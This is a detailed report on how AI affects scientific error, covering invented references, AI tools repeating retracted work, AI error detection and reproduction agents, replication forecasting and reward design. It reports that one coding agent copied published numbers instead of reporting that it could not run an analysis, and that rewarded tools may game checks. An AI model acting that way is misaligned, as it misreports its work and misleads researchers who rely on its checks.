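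Paper mills were already growing before they could use chatbots. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* used software to find papers whose titles and abstracts resemble those of retracted mill papers, though a resemblance doesn't prove that a mill wrote them. It flagged 261,245 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, or 9.87% of the total. The flagged share of each year's papers rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s.

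The number of flagged papers peaked in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and fell slightly over the next two years. Paper mills may have shrunk, or they may have started using language models to write papers that no longer resemble their earlier ones.

*Estimating scientific coherence using population-level indicators and research production data* cites estimates that paper mills produce 1.5% to 5% of all scientific papers. At those rates, about 46,000 to 152,000 of the roughly 3 million articles that the citation index Scopus lists for 2024 would come from mills. The Retraction Watch Database contains about 66,000 retractions from all years.

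A direct link between AI use and unsound work is harder to establish. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) searched titles and abstracts for 12 words that language models overuse. In 2024, at least one of them appeared in 15.8% of retracted papers, compared with 8.1% of published papers. The study cautions that this doesn't show that AI use caused the retractions. Many authors use AI only to translate or polish sound work, and critics may look harder at papers that sound machine-written.

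### Invented references

A language model asked for sources sometimes makes them up, with plausible titles and the names of real researchers. A made-up reference in a published paper shows that no author, referee or editor looked the source up, though it doesn't make the paper's finding unsound. Made-up references are also much easier to count than unsound findings, because a checker only has to establish whether the cited work exists.

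In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to databases of published work. Misprints and gaps in the databases had always left some references unmatched, but the unmatched share was stable until late 2022. It then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. The researchers count the excess over the earlier rate as invented references. By August 2025, this excess had reached 0.27% of references in a large archive of biomedical journal articles, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint server used mainly by social scientists. Assuming the trend up to August continued, they estimate that 146,932 invented references were added to the four collections they studied in 2025.

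An audit that Maxim Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in May 2026 found 4,046 fabricated references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers from 2023 to early 2026, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that number for the biomedical archive in August 2025 alone.

Differences in method probably explain much of this gap. The audit checked only references with a standard identifier, which an invented reference may well lack, so its count is a minimum. The other estimate would also include references that became harder to match after 2022 for other reasons. But both studies found a steep rise. In the audit, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Paper mills or deliberate fraud may account for some of these cases.

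Existing checks stop few invented references. Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted, yet 78.8% of the invented references were in accepted manuscripts. They also traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their later journal versions, where about 85% of the invented references remained.

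Correction afterwards is even rarer. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted when his team checked. Many were less than a year old, so the figure will probably fall. But anyone can find this fault in a minute by searching for the title, and a hidden flaw in the data is unlikely to be found sooner.

Invented references are also more common in review articles (16.7 per 10,000 papers) than in other articles (10.6 per 10,000). Reviews have longer reference lists, which may explain the difference. Topaz began the audit after an editor questioned a source in his manuscript. A chatbot he was using to polish the text had inserted the source, and he had missed it when he checked the references.

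Researchers who cite nonexistent works are also publishing much more than before. Zhao and colleagues compared them with others who published in the same field at the same time. Those who cited nonexistent works had published less than the comparison group before 2023, but by 2025 their output had grown 1.3 to 3.1 times as much, depending on the collection of papers. AI could explain this, but many of them were at the start of their careers, when output usually grows quickly. Most of the affected papers had only a few invented references among many real ones, so a search for obviously fake papers would miss them.

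Hallucinated references may be a temporary problem, since a tool that looks up each source before citing it should invent far fewer. A Retraction Watch headline in late November 2026 said that they "may be a thing of the past". Published papers will take time to show any improvement, because biomedical papers typically appear 100 to 200 days after submission. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that verified cases at one computing-education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, but still calls them relatively rare.

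### Do AI tools repeat retracted work?

AI can also increase the harm from unsound papers already in print by presenting their findings to new readers. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a June 2025 test of four research tools, with questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, and none of the tools mentioned a retraction. Consensus then added several sources of retraction data, and in August it cited only five of the papers.

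*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026), a larger test done at about the same time, asked the free versions of nine tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, including whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Three tools designed for research, including Consensus, did not answer all five correctly for any paper. When the questions asked only for an overview of the topic, the tools presented between 2 and 8 of the 15 papers without a warning. Under the study's strict scoring, an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" but not retracted counted as wrong.

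Tools that can't search the web do worse. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three such models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers, all retracted well before the models' training ended. The models identified only 12% to 18% of them as retracted. They very rarely labelled an unretracted paper as retracted, but retractions are so rare that most of the ordinary papers they labelled this way had not been retracted. When the models were given the full texts of about 34,000 journal articles, 55 of their 63 retraction labels were wrong. Even for retracted papers, the detailed reasons the models gave were usually wrong.

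When biomedical papers cite a study after its retraction, only about 5% of the citations acknowledge the retraction. For *AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025), Yao, Gu and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. It drew on retracted papers in 74 answers and pointed out the retraction in well over half of those. This task was easier than writing a paper, because each question pointed to one study and naming that study was the correct answer. Still, the result suggests that a tool with good retraction data could warn readers more reliably than human authors do. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, also found that some literature tools flagged a well-publicised retraction.

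None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, so they can't show how often today's best tools repeat retracted work. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI research agents on it routinely:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning / all citations that support a claim)

An agent that supports its claims with 40 papers, two of them retracted, would still score 0.95. The score should also reflect how much those claims depend on each paper, because one fabricated trial can reverse the conclusion of a medical review.

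Retraction data can't help with unsound papers that no journal has retracted, so a tool has to weigh the evidence for those itself. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested agents that search for documents and write reports, and found that a single plausible but misleading document could lead them to a wrong answer, even when the right answer was in the available records.

### Does it matter if nobody reads them?

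The backlog formula gives every unsound paper the same weight, even though an unread paper misleads no one. If mass-produced papers attract few readers, and careless ones are easy to spot, a backlog of 100,000 could do less harm than a single influential fabrication such as the codeine report. In that case, the main harm from mass-produced papers would be the time that moderators and referees spend on them.

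Submissions to arXiv in September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a small proportion of authors take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. SocArXiv, a social science server, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026).

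But mass-produced papers could also delay the detection of errors in other people's work, even if only preprint screeners and referees read them. These people often have the same skills as those who find errors in published work, and some do both. An hour spent rejecting a worthless manuscript leaves them less time to check an influential paper.

Papers that few people read can still have influence. A systematic review is supposed to include every eligible trial, however obscure, and an AI search tool may retrieve a paper that no specialist would have chosen. The evidence on invented references also doesn't support the idea that careless work is quickly caught. No study has yet followed a sample of mass-produced papers for several years to record who cites them, which reviews include them and when someone first exposes their faults.

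## Can AI shorten the time to detection?

AI can already shorten the detection lag for errors that show up in a paper's text, data or code. It has helped much less with claims that only new data can test. A person needs to confirm most of its warnings, and it can't make a journal act on them.

The best reason to expect AI to shorten the lag is that it makes close examination cheap, and many unsound papers last because nobody examines them closely. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), the model that found the most errors cost about $0.30 per paper. At that price, checking the 3 million or so articles that Scopus lists for 2024 would cost about $900,000. Developers could also run each new model on the entire literature, which human referees could never reread. An error that every reader missed in 2010 would then last only until a model could detect it.

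How far this works depends on what it takes to check a claim.

### Mathematical proofs

A formal proof checker, such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms and earlier results. Once someone has written the proof in the checker's language, the program checks it almost immediately, and the outcome doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the result. A person must still confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper.

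Errors in AI-generated mathematics can come to light very quickly, even without a full formal check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 preprints about 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error in one manuscript invalidated a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A complete formal check would have caught the error before release. The one-day lag applies only to these three manuscripts, since others in the collection may contain errors that nobody has found yet.

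Translating an ordinary paper into a proof checker's language is slow and expensive. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, argues that a specific objection is usually enough without it. A reader can confirm a counterexample in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported a mistake in five of them, and all five were real. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, where a co-author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier. But nobody knows how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

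### Errors visible in the paper

In May 2025, language models were poor at finding serious errors in scientific papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors from 83 papers. The papers' own authors had acknowledged every error, and each had led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched one in the benchmark.

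A year later, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reported that the tool found 26 of 29 errors (89.7%) in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. The tool divides a paper into segments and has separate agents check each one. The underlying model alone found 16.

The rise from 21.1% to 89.7% exaggerates the progress. Google's test covered only errors in equations and proofs and used a more flexible grading method. OpenAI's o3 had already found 62.6% of such errors when Son and colleagues counted an error as found if any of four attempts caught it. Google's newer model may also have been trained on some of the corrections.

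Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, avoided that last problem by planting 357 errors in 30 preprints posted after the models' training had ended. Of the twelve AI reviewers they tested, the best one found 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers and another found 81% in machine-learning papers. For most systems, the false-positive rate on clean copies was below 10%. The choice of model mattered most. With the same instructions, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points.

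Access to sources also helped. In astrophysics, the researchers' own system, which had to open the cited papers, found 46.7% of the planted citation errors. No other system found more than 26.7%.

Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system pointed out that the authors might have left out unfavourable results. This fits the earlier finding that a model shown only the paper could not reliably detect selective reporting.

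These recent tests didn't include duplicated images, the main evidence against the amyloid paper. In SPOT, o3 found none of the duplicated figures in four attempts, while the older GPT-4.1 found 44%. Both models are now out of date, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 published papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. It flagged an average of 4.7 possible mistakes per paper. Experts examined 316 of these and confirmed 263 (83%). In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted errors.

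Most of the mistakes were minor, but one paper from 2018 had overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold, and the error had apparently stood for about seven years. The Black Spatula Project is also investigating how well language models can find numerical, methodological and citation errors, according to Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*.

### Analyses with shared data and code

AI agents have become much better at rerunning published analyses. In 2024 the best agent completed 19% of the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, a test based on papers with available data and code. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports scores of about 90% to 100% for the top agents on a corrected version of the test.

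*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on 54 papers. Anthropic's Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right, and every task right for 78% of the papers. The figures for OpenAI's Codex were 62.1% and 35.8%. Nearly all the tasks involved results that the researchers had already reproduced themselves, so these figures measure the agents' skill, not the reliability of social science.

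Missing material is the main obstacle when AI checks real collections of papers. *Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) applied an AI workflow to 384 political science papers. The workflow reproduced all or nearly all of the main estimates for more than 90% of the papers with accessible data and code. Nearly all the failures came from missing or restricted data. Across the whole sample, the success rate rose from under a third to about 80% after journals adopted transparency policies. An agent can therefore check a new paper within days if the journal enforces data sharing, but it can't recover an unreleased dataset.

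Agents can sometimes reproduce results without the original code. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods for 48 papers with reproducible results. The three best agents got the direction of the effect right for about 85% to 91% of the estimates. Most errors arose because the papers didn't fully describe their methods, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the published result is wrong.

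The same caution applies to an audit of 168 papers presented as talks at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports that 92 of the papers had at least five claims that the agents could check. The agents reproduced at least 80% of those claims for only eight papers. Some failures came from missing files or incompatible software. In one of the more serious cases, a paper advertised a method that trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%.

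An AI agent checks a finding less reliably when it knows the published answer. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. Claude Code recognised all of them when it had only the replication files, but only 63.3% when it also had the paper. It tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that it could not run the analysis. Hiding the results from the agent would therefore make its check more independent.

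AI help can also make human checkers less thorough. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment that randomly assigned 288 researchers to teams that worked without AI, used ChatGPT as an assistant or let ChatGPT lead. The teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results, the AI-assisted teams 91% and the AI-led teams 37%. The teams without AI also found significantly more major coding errors than the AI-assisted teams. The agents described above have since far surpassed ChatGPT's 2024 performance, but nobody has repeated the coding-error comparison with current tools.

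### Claims that only new data can test

For these claims, AI can forecast the outcome of a replication but can't replace the replication itself. The SCORE programme's machine forecasts were not consistently effective. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* describes three systems that failed to distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not.

The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition, the Predicting Replicability Challenge. Teams received the claim, details of the paper and its main statistics, and their software estimated the probability that the claim would replicate. The organisers judged the estimates by their *Brier score*, the average of

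(forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it fails. A forecaster who knows nothing about the claims can score 0.25 by giving each one a probability of 0.5.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
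| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between the top- and bottom-rated fifths (percentage points) | 4 | 45 | 32 |

Before round two, the teams received the replication results from round one as additional training data. The Center for Open Science then set a target of scoring consistently below 0.20. A forecaster who gave every claim either a 72% or a 28% chance, and was right 72% of the time, would almost reach it. Human forecasters in SCORE did about as well. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a summary of the first two rounds, reports that the median accuracy was 51% in round one and 63% in round two, but that the best models matched or beat some earlier forecasts of the same claims.

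Round three was a setback, since seven of the 15 teams did worse than someone who always guessed 0.5. In its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, the Center for Open Science suggests that teams may have expected too many successes. More than half of the claims had replicated in the earlier rounds, but only 46% did in round three. The round-three claims also came from a different project, on health behaviour. With only 41 claims, luck could account for some of the decline. The published scores somewhat overstate how well the teams did, because they show only each team's best set of predictions.

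AI forecasts, like human ones, can still help replicators choose which claims to test. In round three, 71% of the claims in the lowest-rated fifth failed to replicate, compared with 54% of all claims. But each replication would take as long as before.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose 2% of 10,000 papers are unsound, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It will catch 180 of the 200 unsound papers and raise 490 false alarms about the other 9,800. Only 27% of its 670 alarms will be correct. If a person needs five hours to investigate each alarm, investigating them all will take 3,350 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work.

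| | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% unsound, 5% of sound papers flagged | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 2% unsound, 1% of sound papers flagged | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 20% unsound, 5% of sound papers flagged | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| First case, with a second independent check | 162 | about 25 | 87% |

False alarms are a problem mainly when the flaw is rare. Bianchi and colleagues' checker was right 83% of the time largely because small mistakes are common. The experts judged only 86 of its 316 reports (27%) to be real mistakes that might affect how readers understood or used the paper. The share would probably be lower among AI papers in general, because the sample included only papers in which the checker had reported a potentially serious mistake.

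A second check would bring its full benefit only if its errors were independent of the first check's, which is unlikely if both checkers are AI models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a test in which nine AI judges made the same errors so often that together they were worth only about two independent votes.

The amount of work also depends on how long a person needs to check each alarm. A reader can dismiss a false alarm about arithmetic in minutes, but a university may need years to investigate suspected fraud. More than a third of the ICML authors who answered a survey about Google's tool did not rate its comments as mostly factual. An editor would need longer than those authors to sort through the same comments, because the authors knew their own papers well.

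### Does earlier detection bring earlier correction?

AI can shorten the time to detection by catching errors before publication, when authors want to fix them. Google offered its tool to authors who were about to submit papers to ICML and STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered the survey, 35.4% said it had found an error in their theory that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% had run new experiments. At STOC, 11.6% of 124 respondents reported such an error. Satisfied authors may have been more likely to respond, but some of these errors would otherwise have reached print.

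Jayaram and colleagues warn that such tools could also make weak papers look stronger by removing their obvious faults, though their survey can't show how often this happened. Training on approval carries the same risk.

Conferences can also ask authors to fix problems while their papers are being checked. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes how authors at the MLSys 2026 conference fixed or clarified problems that an AI agent had found, and how the agent then checked their responses. It also warns that audit mistakes can lead to wrong conclusions about a paper, so authors need a chance to reply.

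AI helps less after publication. Even if it found every flaw on the first day, journals would still take months or years to act, and hundreds of extra reports could slow them further. Castillo-Ramirez notes that mathematics journals rarely publish corrections, and suggests linking each paper to a public record of reported mistakes that shows whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. Readers could then learn of a reported mistake before the journal acts.

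### Rewarding tools for later results

Developers could reward a research tool when its findings pass a later check, instead of when a reviewer likes the paper. The replication competition does this for forecasting tools. In its second round, the Center for Open Science awarded prizes according to how well the forecasts matched the replication results, and the first prize was $15,000.

A faster option is to reward papers whose results an agent can reproduce. In *The Replication Engine*, Brodeur and Barbarioli propose a system that would automatically reproduce computational findings at publication, starting with a three-year, $10 million pilot. Its verdicts could serve as a reward within days. But a tool could earn that reward with a chance result if its code ran correctly.

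Rewarding successful replications is closer to the real goal, but whether a replication counts as successful depends on the measure. Lee points out that the success rate in the large psychology project ranged from 36% to 68% across measures, so a tool trained on one measure may do badly on another. Training data are also scarce. Lee describes a well-known forecasting model trained on the results of only 96 replications.

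Lee also warns that people tend to use such scores for purposes they don't suit. Librarians originally used the journal impact factor to decide which journals to buy, but others later used it to judge individual articles and researchers. Similarly, people could treat a score that predicts one kind of replication as a general measure of whether to believe a paper.

A tool rewarded for every successful replication might also learn to test only obvious ideas. Developers could counter this by scoring each outcome as 1 for success or 0 for failure, then subtracting the forecast probability of success. The tool would gain 0.7 points if a finding replicated after forecasters gave it a 30% chance, but only 0.05 if they gave it 95%. If the findings failed to replicate, it would lose 0.3 and 0.95 points respectively. The tool would then gain little from obvious findings, but its developers would still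 have to wait for the replications.
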